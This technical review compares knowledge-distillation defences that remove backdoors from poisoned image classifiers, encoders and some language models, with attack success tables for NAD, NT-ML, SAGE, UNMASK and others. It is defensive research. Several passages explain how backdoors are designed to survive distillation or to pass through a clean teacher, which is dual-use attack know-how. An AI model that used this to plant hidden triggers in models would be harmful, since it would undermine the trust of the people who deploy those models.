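The defender first trains a network on the untrusted data in the ordinary way. This network, the teacher, learns the backdoor. The defender then trains a student on the same images, using the teacher's output probabilities in place of the labels. For each image, the defender deletes the probability of the class given by the original label and rescales the others to add up to 1. "Non-target" therefore means every class except the image's own label, and the defender does not need to know which class the attacker chose. If $t$ is the original label and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and student's rescaled probabilities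 for class $i$, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{NT}}=-\sum_{i\neq t}p_i\log q_i$$

Suppose a picture of a dog carries the trigger and the false label "truck". The teacher might output 95% truck, 3% dog, 1% cat and 1% for the other seven classes together. Deleting "truck" leaves 5%, so rescaling to 100% multiplies the remaining probabilities by 20 and gives 60% dog, 20% cat and 20% for the other seven. The student now trains on a triggered image whose most likely class is "dog", and this target does not reward it for linking the trigger to trucks.

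This depends on the teacher still recognising the dog despite its wrong answer, which it usually does. In Huo and Wolter's BadNets network, the true class was among the top two predictions for more than 80% of poisoned images. The same deletion also helps against clean-label attacks, because it removes "truck", which is still the only label the trigger predicts even though the poisoned images really are trucks.

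Ordinary images lose their labels too, which lowers accuracy by 1.49 points on average on CIFAR-10, but the remaining probabilities still show which classes look alike.

Deleting the label weakens the backdoor but rarely removes it. The loss for the triggered dog image excludes the "truck" output, so training neither strengthens that output nor directly suppresses it. After this stage, the ASR for BadNets was still 91.17%. The student presumably starts from the teacher's weights, which contain the backdoor, because a new network trained this way would be unlikely to learn to associate the trigger with trucks.

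In the mutual-learning stage, both networks train on the clean set using the true labels. The student also learns from the teacher's full output probabilities, and the teacher learns from the student's activations in each layer, which should weaken the teacher's backdoor units. In Huo and Wolter's tests, accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) both stayed high when only the student learned from the other network, and both were low when only the teacher did. Mutual learning gave a low ASR and good accuracy.

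In NT-ML, the teacher matches raw activations, and using attention maps instead barely changed the average attack success rate (3.49% instead of 3.30%). In NAD, matching raw activations had left the backdoor almost intact. The results probably differ because NT-ML's student, the network the defender keeps, never has to copy its teacher's activations.

The CIFAR-10 results below use 5% clean data. BPP's trigger is a subtle reduction in the number of colours. Narcissus is a clean-label attack that uses public images from outside the training set to create its trigger.

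| Attack | ASR, no defence | After non-target training | After full NT-ML | After NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.89% | 91.17% | 1.84% | 3.74% |
| WaNet | 92.34% | 85.40% | 0.89% | 0.94% |
| BPP | 99.22% | 96.67% | 2.57% | 4.70% |
| Clean-label with adversarial noise | 99.97% | 45.89% | 1.92% | 44.86% |
| Refool | 90.69% | 78.82% | 3.62% | 4.24% |
| Narcissus | 86.48% | 71.92% | 8.96% | 13.34% |
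| Average | 94.43% | 78.31% | 3.30% | 11.97% |

Average clean accuracy was 88.02% for NT-ML and 86.90% for NAD. Most of NT-ML's advantage in attack success rate (ASR) comes from one clean-label attack. Without that attack, the average ASR would be 3.58% for NT-ML and 5.39% for NAD. Narcissus was the hardest attack for NT-ML, though none of the five other defences did better against it.

The comparison also varies by dataset. On German traffic signs, NT-ML's ASR averaged 3.79% and NAD's 25.06%, with the largest gap against BPP. On CIFAR-100, NAD's ASR was slightly lower (3.34% against 3.88%), but its clean accuracy was more than five percentage points lower. When Huo and Wolter reduced the clean set to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, NT-ML had the lowest worst-case ASR of any defence across the six attacks. Its lead was smaller at 5% and 10%.

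NT-ML has an important advantage in these comparisons because it uses the full training set of 45,000 images, while NAD uses only the finished model and the clean set. NT-ML also takes longer. Huo and Wolter's timings show that non-target training adds about 70% to the original training time. They used the same two loss weights for every attack, but chose them using a score that includes the ASR on the CIFAR-10 attacks, which a real defender could not measure.

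### The poisoned model as its own teacher

A poisoned network classifies clean images normally, so a student can learn the ordinary task from its outputs on them without being shown the backdoor. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the poisoned network itself as a frozen teacher. The student starts as a copy of the teacher with about a fifth of its weights replaced by random values, from 1% in the earliest layers to 27% in the last blocks. It is then trained to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities on clean, unlabeled images.

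The random weights are essential because an exact copy of the teacher would already match it, so the loss would be zero and training would change nothing. Randomising mostly the early layers instead lowered the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 3.74% to 2.11%, but clean accuracy dropped from 91.59% to 86.30%.

Pang and colleagues compared this method with NAD using 2,500 images and averaged each result over 14 poisoned models. On CIFAR-10, the method's ASR was 3.74%, compared with 11.26% for NAD, and clean accuracy was nearly the same. On traffic signs, its ASR was 0.54%, compared with 31.83% for NAD, but NAD's clean accuracy was almost three points higher.

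NAD again did poorly against the clean-label attack with adversarial noise, leaving an ASR of 52.74% on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.81% for unlabelled distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning left 97.14%, so NAD's fine-tuned teacher was probably still badly poisoned. NAD did better than unlabelled distillation against WaNet, the image-warping attack, leaving 1.03% compared with 9.86%. Unlabelled distillation's ASR rose to 16.67% with twice as many images.

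The images can even come from a different task. With 2,500 images from Tiny-ImageNet, a general photograph collection, the repaired CIFAR-10 networks kept 91.06% accuracy and had an average ASR of 15.32%, but the ASR against Blend was 61.75%. Adding more of these photographs made the results worse for Blend and two other subtle triggers, perhaps because some of the photographs contain faint noise that resembles the triggers. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) argues more generally that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student if its trigger occurs naturally in the clean data.

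The poisoned model becomes a more useful teacher if the defender can find the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents UNMASK, a method for repairing language models that predict many words in parallel. UNMASK first identifies the trigger word. A frozen copy of the poisoned model then receives a clean prompt, while the student receives the same prompt with the trigger and learns to match the copy's predictions. With 512 unlabelled prompts, this reduced the average ASR from 95% to 1%.

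### Layers that teach each other

Self-attention distillation uses one part of a network as the teacher for another, so it requires no separate teacher model. *Redeem Myself* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAGE, which trains the deep layers to match the attention maps of the shallow layers, which are assumed to be less affected by the backdoor. SAGE also adjusts the learning rate according to accuracy on clean samples. Across eight attacks and four datasets, it reduced the ASR by as much as 90% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 3%.

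In *From Toxic to Trustworthy*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues reversed SAGE's direction by attaching temporary classifiers to the shallower parts of the network and training these parts to match the deepest one. With 5% of CIFAR-10 as clean data, this reduced the average ASR over five attacks from 97.03% to 4.49%, while NAD reduced it to 49.49%. Since both directions can work, cleaner shallow layers may not be the main reason for SAGE's success.

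The method has an optional further stage that uses the poisoned training images without their labels. The network labels the images it is confident about, then trains on distorted versions of them. Clean accuracy rose from 90.04% to 95.20%, and the ASR fell to 1.89%. But this stage fails if the backdoor is still active, because the network then confidently gives triggered images the attacker's label and trains on those wrong labels. Without the earlier repair, the ASR for the Blend attack stayed at 99.93%.

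### What each method requires

| Method | Teacher | Clean data in the main tests | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Fine-tuned copy | 5%, labelled | A suitable beta |
| ARGD | Fine-tuned copy | 5%, labelled | None |
| GraphNAD | Fine-tuned copy | 3%, labelled | A graph network with several layers |
| NT-ML | Network trained on the poisoned data | 5%, labelled | The poisoned training set and control of training |
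| Unlabelled distillation | The poisoned model | 2,500 images, no labels | Randomisation rates for each layer |
| UNMASK | The poisoned model | 512 prompts, no labels | The trigger |
| SAGE | Shallow layers of the same model | A small set | None |
| *From Toxic to Trustworthy* | Deepest part of the same model | 5%, labelled | Temporary classifiers; poisoned images for the optional stage |

Someone who downloads a model usually cannot use NT-ML, because they lack the model's training set. Someone who trains a model on data scraped from the web can use any of the image methods, and has good reason to consider NT-ML if trusted images are scarce. Distillation without labels has the fewest requirements for repairing a downloaded image classifier, but a defender with no labels cannot measure clean accuracy. The best available check is how often the repaired network and the original agree on clean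 images that the defender did not use to repair the network or choose the repair settings.

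## How clean the teacher and the data must be

In Li and colleagues' tests, NAD's students ended with an average ASR of 7.22%, although their fine-tuned teachers probably averaged about 37%. If the students had copied their teachers faithfully, they would have copied the backdoor too.

### Why the student ends up cleaner than its teacher

The gap appears for every attack. In this table, the fine-tuning baseline again stands in for the teachers.

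| Attack | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after NAD |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.18% | 4.77% |
| Trojan | 71.76% | 19.63% |
| Blend | 36.60% | 4.04% |
| Clean-label with adversarial noise | 75.08% | 9.18% |
| SIG | 9.18% | 2.52% |
| Refool | 14.38% | 3.18% |

The students kept between a ninth and just over a quarter of the ASR. The teacher still matters, because the two worst teachers (for the Trojan and clean-label attacks) produced the two worst students.

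Repeating NAD brought no further improvement, and neither did repeating ordinary fine-tuning. If the teacher's and student's repairs simply accumulated, as Li and colleagues argue, more rounds should have removed more of the backdoor. One round with a teacher therefore achieves something that extra fine-tuning does not.

They also tried four pairings of teacher and student:

| Teacher | Student at the start | Result |
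|---|---|---|
| Poisoned network | Fine-tuned copy | ASR fell slightly |
| Fine-tuned copy | Poisoned network (standard NAD) | Average ASR of 7.22% |
| Fine-tuned copy | Fine-tuned copy | ASR fell sharply |
| New network trained on the clean set | Poisoned network | Average ASR fell by more than 80%, with a large loss of accuracy |

The improvement from the third pairing is surprising because, if teacher and student are the same fine-tuned copy, their attention maps match at the outset and the distillation term is zero. The improvement must then begin with the classification term, whose early updates are large enough to cut clean accuracy to 47% in the first epoch of the run described earlier. After these updates disrupt the network, the labels and the teacher's maps restore its behaviour on clean images but not its response to the trigger, because no image in the clean set contains the trigger.

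A teacher's own backdoor can matter even when the teacher is accurate on clean images. In the first pairing, the original poisoned network had that accuracy but made a poor teacher. Pang and colleagues did get low ASRs with a fully poisoned teacher, but they first replaced part of the student's weights with random values, and the student matched only the teacher's output probabilities. The poisoned teacher may have failed in the first pairing because its attention maps reveal more of the backdoor on clean images than its outputs do, or because the student needed more disruption than fine-tuning gave it.

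### Teachers that never had the backdoor

An independent teacher, one not derived from the poisoned network, allows a more direct test of how much the teacher's purity matters. Li and colleagues trained five such teachers from scratch on 5% of CIFAR-10 and used each to repair the same BadNets student, a WRN-16-1. In this name and those below, the first number is the network's depth in layers and the second is a width multiplier.

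| Teacher | Teacher's clean accuracy | Student's clean accuracy | Student's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-10-2 | 63.78% | 78.36% | 4.68% |
| WRN-16-1 | 61.21% | 74.53% | 4.55% |
| WRN-16-2 | 64.25% | 78.68% | 3.04% |
| WRN-40-1 | 63.35% | 78.87% | 2.95% |
| WRN-40-2 | 64.53% | 79.07% | 3.74% |

A fine-tuned teacher gave ASRs of about 4% to 5% against the same attack, so removing the backdoor from the teacher entirely gained very little. Ordinary fine-tuning had already reduced the ASR to about 17%. Against the Trojan attack, however, it left an ASR of about 72%, and an independent teacher worked better than a fine-tuned one. A completely clean teacher seems to matter most when ordinary fine-tuning has failed, but without the trigger, the defender can't tell whether it has.

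The students of independent teachers were less accurate than the fine-tuned teacher's student, which reached 81.17%, but they were still 13 to 16 points more accurate than their own teachers. They started with the weights of a network trained on the full dataset, learned from the true labels, and imitated only the teacher's attention maps.

The teacher's architecture made little difference to the ASR. An attention map has no channels, so a narrow student can match a wide teacher. The teacher that shared the student's architecture produced the least accurate student, by almost four points, but it was also the least accurate teacher. With only one result for each architecture, the gap may also be chance.

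### The size of the clean set

The clean set limits both the teacher and the student. When Li and colleagues reduced this set from 5% of the training data to 1%, or 500 images, NAD's average ASR rose to 35.93%, and the repaired networks lost 4.69 points of clean accuracy. NAD with 500 images was about as effective against the backdoors as ordinary fine-tuning with 2,500.

Some of this may come from shorter training. Ten epochs on 500 images make only about 80 weight updates, compared with about 400 on the larger set. Li and colleagues do not separate the effect of fewer images from the effect of fewer updates. By contrast, when Xia and colleagues ran NAD with 1% clean data, it removed most of the backdoor but also much of the accuracy. With so few images, the training settings seem to determine which result occurs.

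At 20%, or 10,000 clean images, NAD's ASR was close to zero, while ordinary fine-tuning's was still about 10 points higher. An independent teacher lowered the ASR by 0.15 points more than the fine-tuned teacher did, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points more, so Li and colleagues still preferred the fine-tuned teacher.

### Pre-trained encoders

Han and colleagues separated the roles of teacher and student more fully in tests on poisoned encoders. They trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10, poisoned them with two attacks, and repaired them with 5% of the clean training images. They then measured accuracy and ASR on classifiers for three other tasks: traffic signs (GTSRB), house numbers (SVHN) and ten classes of everyday objects (STL10).

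One attack, BadEncoder, alters the encoder's training so that any image with the trigger gets features like those of the target class. The other, BASSL, only adds poisoned images to the training data. The student in each repair was the poisoned encoder itself, a new encoder first trained on the small clean set ("warm-up" training), or an encoder with random weights. These are the results against BadEncoder with a fine-tuned teacher:

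| Encoder | GTSRB ASR | SVHN ASR | STL10 ASR | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.64% | 99.14% | 99.73% | 99.17% | 75.92% |
| Fine-tuned teacher alone | 5.23% | 37.06% | 22.51% | 21.60% | 68.03% |
| Poisoned student | 6.44% | 51.71% | 24.37% | 27.50% | 69.54% |
| Warm-up student | 5.06% | 28.53% | 12.23% | 15.27% | 68.81% |
| Student with random weights | 5.63% | 34.95% | 11.88% | 17.48% | 70.22% |

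The third row is standard NAD. Its students were worse than their teacher on all three tasks, so a defender would have done better to keep the teacher and skip the distillation. Li and colleagues found the opposite, which means a student is not reliably cleaner than its teacher. Changing the student's starting point nearly halved the ASR with little effect on accuracy.

The paper's text gives 15.27% as the average for standard NAD, but in the tables this is the warm-up student's average. The abstract reports a fall from 80.87% to 27.51%, which compares an average over both attacks with a result for BadEncoder alone. Two pairs of accuracy and ASR values for GTSRB, in the last two rows above, are identical to results for other pairings, which suggests copying errors. Most of the difference between the students comes from SVHN and STL10, where the results for this teacher have no such repeats.

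Against BASSL, distillation did help the poisoned student, which had an average ASR of 9.32%, compared with 13.91% for the fine-tuned teacher alone. The average was 8.87% for the warm-up student and 5.89% for the student with random weights. In both attacks, the student that began with the backdoor had the highest ASR of the three students.

A cleaner teacher did not always produce a cleaner student. Han and colleagues compared fine-tuning with three other ways of making a teacher. Fine-pruning deletes units before fine-tuning, ANP deletes units that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances, and MOTH reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the encoder to ignore it. The average ASRs against BadEncoder were:

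| Teacher | Teacher alone | Poisoned student | Warm-up student | Student with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 21.60% | 27.50% | 15.27% | 17.48% |
| Fine-pruning | 24.51% | 19.67% | 15.01% | 17.97% |
| ANP | 29.42% | 32.48% | 25.23% | 17.37% |
| MOTH | 34.35% | 17.51% | 19.28% | 18.52% |

(The paper prints 29.51% for the fine-pruned teacher, but the three results behind that average give 24.51%.)

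The MOTH teacher had the highest ASR but produced the cleanest of the poisoned students, although that student's accuracy was about six points lower than with the fine-tuned teacher. Students with random weights ended at about 18% ASR with every teacher, so the teacher's ASR apparently did not affect theirs. Their accuracy varied much more, from 52.99% with MOTH to 70.22% with fine-tuning. Han and colleagues recommend a fine-tuned teacher with a warm-up student. That is a reasonable default, but with the same teacher, a student with random weights did almost as well on ASR and slightly better on accuracy.

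An ASR of 18% may also overstate the backdoor's effect, because the paper's formula, as written, counts every stamped image, including those that already belong to the target class. STL10 has ten classes of equal size, so an accurate classifier with no backdoor would have an ASR of about 10%. Seven of the eight STL10 results for warm-up students and students with random weights lie between 10.8% and 17.4%, so several of these encoders may have had almost no backdoor left. The eighth is 1.81%, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

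SVHN was the hardest task for nearly every combination. Han and colleagues attribute this to the images, which often show neighbouring digits beside the one to be classified. Even students with random weights had ASRs of 27% to 36% on SVHN, so part of the 51.71% ASR for standard NAD probably comes from ordinary misclassification.

Matching raw activations left the backdoor almost intact in Li and colleagues' poisoned student, perhaps because its teacher had begun as a copy of it. Han and colleagues' warm-up student had no such connection to its teacher. Its average ASR against BadEncoder was 15.94% when it matched raw features and 15.27% when it matched attention maps like NAD's, with nearly the same accuracy. So raw matching is not always harmful, and the choice of loss seems to matter less when the student starts without the backdoor. A second attention-based loss lowered average accuracy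 to 55.54%, so attention does not guarantee a good result.

The researchers then varied the attack and the encoder. On STL10, distillation worked against triggers of up to 10 by 10 pixels but left an ASR of 36.27% for a 15 by 15 trigger, which covers more than a fifth of a CIFAR-sized image. The ASR after distillation was lower for deeper encoders, at 10.05% for ResNet-34 and 12.27% for ResNet-50, compared with 24.37% for ResNet-18. Among three newer attacks, distillation reduced the ASR of two from 44.05% and 76.68% to about 10%, but that of BLTO only from 52.45% to 40.95%. BLTO optimises its trigger together with the encoder's features, which may tie the backdoor to features that the encoder needs for ordinary images.

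*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) chooses which layers of an unclean teacher the student should learn from, based on an estimate of how much each layer has in common with the teacher's final features. With less than 5% clean data, its method outperformed seven other defences against two attacks on encoders.

### Poisoned images in the clean set

All these repairs assume that the clean set contains no poisoned images. If a defender has to select it from scraped or purchased data, some may get through. *Meta-Sift* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on two repair methods, using 1,000 traffic-sign images and a BadNets backdoor with an ASR of 97.4%.

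I-BAU reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 12.58% when all 1,000 images were clean, but only to 81.82% when eight were poisoned. After Neural Cleanse, the ASR was 18.83% with a clean set and 62.67% with 30 poisoned images. Both methods estimate a trigger, stamp it on some of the clean images and train the network to give the correct label anyway. The poisoned images train it to give the attacker's label instead. I-BAU stamps fewer images, so fewer poisoned ones can cancel its effect.

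Zeng and colleagues did not test NAD, but it may be at least as vulnerable. A poisoned image with the attacker's label would strengthen the backdoor during the teacher's fine-tuning and again through the student's classification loss. Matching the teacher's attention maps for that image would also train the student to respond to the trigger. NAD does not train on stamped, correctly labelled images that could counteract this. The proportion of poisoned images that defeated I-BAU would amount to 20 images in a clean set of 2,500.

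Careful inspection does not reliably find poisoned images. People were good at spotting poisoned images with wrong labels, though they still missed some. When the attack left the labels correct, people did little better than random selection. Several automated methods did worse than random selection against attacks that changed labels.

Meta-Sift looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other, because poisoned images differ systematically from clean ones. It selected sets with no poisoned images under a wide range of attacks. *SAGE* (2026), a data-cleaning method unrelated to the self-attention method of the same name, does not need a fully clean set. It learns from a small set of verified examples, some clean and some poisoned.

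### A clean teacher with poisoned distillation images

A clean teacher gives the student some protection against bad labels. Suppose a distillation image shows a deer with a trigger and is falsely labeled "frog". The teacher still classifies the image as "deer", so its output trains the student toward "deer" while the label trains it toward "frog".

*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured this protection on CIFAR-10 by varying the teacher's share of the loss. The ASR of an ordinary poisoning attack was close to 100% when the student learned only from labels and close to zero when it learned only from the teacher. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100.

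They then showed how an attacker who can study the teacher can defeat this protection. Even a clean network makes mistakes, so the attacker can find altered images that still look like deer to a person but that the teacher classifies as frogs. If these images also carry a trigger, the teacher's prediction matches the false label, and the student learns to connect the trigger with frogs even though the teacher has no backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed above roughly 80% at every setting of the teacher's share, even when the student's training did not use the labels at all.

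The attack reached an ASR of about 75% when Ma and colleagues replaced only 10% of the deer images, which is 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and above 95% when they replaced all the deer images. Clean accuracy stayed near 75% throughout. The ASR was at least 99% at every student size they tried, from 11.17 million down to 3.01 million parameters.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers altered the images. Six of the eleven techniques gave attack success rates above 90% when the labels and the teacher had equal weight, but the weakest gave 13%. They suggest that in the weaker cases the student learned to recognise the alteration instead of the trigger, so the trigger alone had little effect at test time.

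The attack also worked with vision transformers on ten classes of ImageNet, where the trigger made students classify chihuahuas as Egyptian cats. The ASR overstates the effect here, because a transformer student distilled from a clean ResNet on clean data already made this mistake on 39% of chihuahua images stamped with the trigger, compared with 98% after poisoning.

Each experiment used a single pair of source and target classes, and the students were new networks trained on large datasets. Ma and colleagues did not test the repair of a poisoned network with a small trusted set. Their result still implies that screening the repair images with a trusted teacher would miss poisoned images like these, because the teacher's predictions match their labels.

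### What a poisoned teacher can pass on

If the teacher is poisoned instead and the images are clean, a new student usually does not inherit the backdoor from common attacks. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, four standard backdoors on ImageNet had ASRs of 97–100% in a ResNet-50 teacher but only 0.09–0.80% in a new ResNet-18 student. The student never saw a trigger during training, so it could not learn the teacher's response to one.

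This protection depends on the images used for distillation. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied distillation for users who have a model but none of its training data. These users generate synthetic images or cut patches from an unrelated photograph. The researchers tested ten backdoors on CIFAR-10. The synthetic images in the table come from ZSKT, a method that searches for images on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ.

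| Backdoor | Teacher's ASR | Student's ASR, 10,000 clean images | Student's ASR, synthetic images | Student's ASR, synthetic images with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (grid) | 99.9% | 4.3% | 96.9% | 0.7% |
| Trojan (3 by 3) | 98.7% | 1.7% | 96.8% | 33.3% |
| Blend | 99.7% | 4.3% | 74.4% | 23.1% |
| SIG | 97.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten | 98.7% | 4.7% | 48.3% | 11.1% |

Hong and colleagues give two reasons why backdoors transfer from teacher to student. First, a search for images on which the two models disagree can find something like the trigger, because the teacher responds strongly to it and the student does not. Second, patches from a photograph, which were produced without the teacher, also transferred backdoors, with ASRs of 99.6% for BadNets and 100% for one Trojan trigger. The teacher's outputs on unfamiliar images must therefore contain information about the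 backdoor even without a deliberate trigger.

They suggest that triggers spread over the whole image transfer less easily than small ones. SIG fits this explanation, but Blend does not, since its trigger also covers the whole image and its ASR was 74.4%. Less of the backdoor transferred from a deeper teacher. The ASR for BadNets was only 4.6% when the teacher had 40 layers instead of 16.

The ABD defence shuffles the channels in the teacher's last layers. This ruins most ordinary predictions, but a trigger usually relies on a few strong channels, so ABD treats an image as suspicious and gives it less influence if its prediction stays the same after the shuffle. If this fails, ABD looks for a disturbance that changes the student's answers on many images at once and trains the student to resist it. Across the ten backdoors, average clean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 72.0% with ABD. ABD can also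 do harm when there is little of a backdoor to remove. With the 40-layer teacher, it raised the ASR from 4.6% to 10.7% and lowered accuracy by more than seven points.

Real images from the right task are safer, but an attacker who expects distillation can design a backdoor to survive it. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* ties the backdoor to a visual pattern that many natural images share, so ordinary distillation images show the student how the teacher responds to it. The students' ASRs on ImageNet were between 94.83% and 98.96%, though the attack left the ResNet-50 teachers with clean accuracy two to four points below a clean network's. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models, with triggers made of words that often occur separately in ordinary text.

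The ASR again depended on the choice of images, and was 0% when the distillation set left out every image of the target class. This is weak evidence that the backdoor was removed, because a student trained without images of a class will rarely predict that class, with or without a backdoor. The defender also doesn't know which class to leave out.

Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, started with a clean teacher and gently trained a backdoor into it, so that the backdoor also slightly changed the teacher's outputs on clean images. Students learned the backdoor from those changes. The attacker used one half of the training set and the victim distilled with the other half, so no poisoned image reached the students.

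They tested three student architectures and three kinds of distillation on two datasets. The lowest and highest ASRs among the three architectures were:

| What the student matched | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (50 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 93.07–99.21% | 69.70–81.43% |
| Internal features | 89.13–99.88% | 91.87–98.54% |
| Relations between examples | 60.77–97.88% | 78.93–95.84% |

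Even a backdoor triggered by a plain white square transferred to the student, with ASRs between 75.26% and 91.42% on CIFAR-10. Backdoors triggered by similar patches had almost disappeared in the other distillation experiments, so how the attacker trains the teacher can matter more than what the trigger looks like.

Wang and Zhao also found a flaw in earlier evidence for this kind of transfer. One earlier attack used a trigger so disruptive that it fooled clean CIFAR-10 networks 85% to 97% of the time. A high ASR from that trigger in a distilled student therefore does not show that the student inherited anything from its teacher. Wang and Zhao's optimised triggers had an ASR below 6% on clean networks, so nearly all the effect in their students came from the teacher.

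These students learned from tens of thousands of images or more, whereas a defender repairing a network may have 2,500. With fewer images, a student might pick up less of the backdoor, but it would also learn less about its ordinary task. In any case, a low ASR for standard attacks does not show that distillation would remove a backdoor designed to survive it.

### Combining several suspect models

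If no single teacher is trustworthy, a defender could combine several. Different suppliers are likely to use different triggers, so most of the models should ignore any given trigger. *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation* (Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh, 2025) tests this with seven models, all poisoned and all with the same target class. The method averages the models' outputs, trains a new teacher on those averages and the true labels of a small clean set, then distills that teacher into a smaller student.

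On MNIST's handwritten digits, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.1% and kept accuracy at 98.9%. CIFAR-10 was harder; its clean set had 4,000 images, and three of the seven triggers were deliberately similar.

| CIFAR-10 model | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single poisoned models | 76.4–99.5% | 72.9–78.8% |
| Average of the seven models' outputs | 12.0% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote of the seven models | 5.1% | 83.1% |
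| Combined teacher | 2.6% | 68.6% |
| Student | 5.4% | 66.8% |
| Clean network, for comparison | 2.9% | 85.3% |

The student resisted the triggers no better than a simple majority vote among seven models, and its accuracy was 16 points lower. Its advantage is size, with 2.8 million parameters compared with about 57 million for the seven models together. A defender who can run all seven would do better to use the majority vote.

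It is also unclear how much the seven models contributed to the combined teacher. A network trained only on 4,000 clean images would also have no backdoor, but Heydari and colleagues do not compare against one. Li and colleagues' independent teachers reached 61% to 65% accuracy with 2,500 images, not far below 68.6%, although the architectures differed.

Both the combined teacher and the student were new networks, so they had to learn the task from the small clean set. Heydari and colleagues did not use the combined teacher to repair one of the seven poisoned models. Doing so might preserve more accuracy, since Li and colleagues' students started from a poisoned network and ended up far more accurate than their weak but clean teachers.

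## Why removal depends on the attack

Even with the same teacher, clean set and training schedule, NAD removes some backdoors much more completely than others. The table shows the ASRs that Li and colleagues measured after fine-tuning and NAD, and adds those for fine-pruning and mode connectivity repair.

| Attack | Trigger | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Mode connectivity repair | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
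| BadNets | 3 by 3 patch | 17.18% | 99.73% | 4.65% | 4.77% |
| Trojan | 3 by 3 patch | 71.76% | 41.00% | 41.25% | 19.63% |
| Blend | Whole image | 36.60% | 93.62% | 64.33% | 4.04% |
| Clean-label with adversarial noise | 3 by 3 patch | 75.08% | 29.88% | 32.95% | 9.18% |
| SIG | Whole image | 9.18% | 74.26% | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Refool | Whole image | 14.38% | 63.49% | 8.76% | 3.18% |

Which backdoors are hardest to remove depends on the defence. Fine-pruning barely affected BadNets, which the other three methods largely removed. It did best against the Trojan and clean-label attacks, which fine-tuning and NAD handled worst. No attack here is strong against every defence, so an explanation has to account for how the backdoor and the repair method interact.

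### An independent test

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested NAD in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, which introduced their own defence, I-BAU. They used a simplified VGG with six convolutional layers and none of a residual network's shortcuts. The attacker poisoned 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, or 20%. The defender had 5,000 clean images, twice as many as in Li and colleagues' main tests, and the researchers measured the result on another 5,000.

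Their triggers included the smooth, low-frequency pattern described earlier and two "invisible" patterns, one that limits the number of pixels changed and one that limits the total size of the changes. The Trojan attack used either a small square or a watermark as its trigger. Before repair, every single-target attack had an ASR above 98%, and clean accuracy was about 85%.

| Attack | Clean accuracy after NAD | ASR after NAD | ASR after fine-pruning | ASR after I-BAU |
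|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.72% | 11.66% | 96.66% | 12.30% |
| Blend | 77.48% | 13.02% | 89.78% | 12.96% |
| Invisible, few pixels | 65.08% | 7.22% | 100% | 9.54% |
| Invisible, small total change | 43.18% | 12.56% | 98.94% | 7.48% |
| Smooth | 77.22% | 54.38% | 9.44% | 18.30% |
| Trojan square | 51.86% | 7.84% | 99.50% | 9.82% |
| Trojan watermark | 56.84% | 0.82% | 99.88% | 3.42% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 75.70% | 2.34% | 66.46% | 10.46% |

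After NAD, the attack success rate (ASR) was 54.38% for the smooth trigger but 13.02% or less for the other single-target triggers. Zeng and colleagues treat an ASR near 10% as chance because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so several of these other backdoors may be nearly gone.

The low ASRs often came with a severe loss of clean accuracy. Zeng and colleagues count a repair as a failure if it leaves an ASR above 20% or lowers clean accuracy by more than ten points. By that standard, NAD succeeded only against BadNets and Blend. It narrowly failed against the all-to-all attack, where it reduced clean accuracy by 10.68 points. I-BAU kept clean accuracy above 80% in every case.

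Zeng and colleagues say they followed the original NAD settings and public code. Those settings suited a different network and included a separate beta for each attack, so some of the accuracy loss may come from poor tuning for the VGG. NAD lost even more accuracy on traffic signs.

### One attack, several results

The ranking of attacks also changes between studies. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues ran NAD against 14 attacks in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This table compares the ASR after NAD for the attacks that Li and colleagues also tested. A dash means Zeng and colleagues did not test the attack.

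| Attack | Li and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.77% | 11.66% | 0.87% |
| Trojan square | 19.63% | 7.84% | 8.60% |
| Blend | 4.04% | 13.02% | 2.22% |
| Clean-label | 9.18% | – | 4.42% |
| SIG | 2.52% | – | 96.47% |
| Refool | 3.18% | – | 99.01% |

SIG was the easiest backdoor for NAD to remove in Li and colleagues' tests, but NAD barely weakened it in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The dataset doesn't explain why their Refool results differ, because both groups tested Refool on traffic signs, where Zhang and colleagues' backdoor kept an attack success rate of 92.99%.

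Results against Blend vary just as widely. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) reports that after NAD, Blend still had an attack success rate of 97.69%, compared with 2.14% for BadNets in the same experiments. The trigger pattern used for Blend also differs between papers. Li and colleagues blended in random noise, while Zeng and colleagues used the Hello Kitty cartoon.

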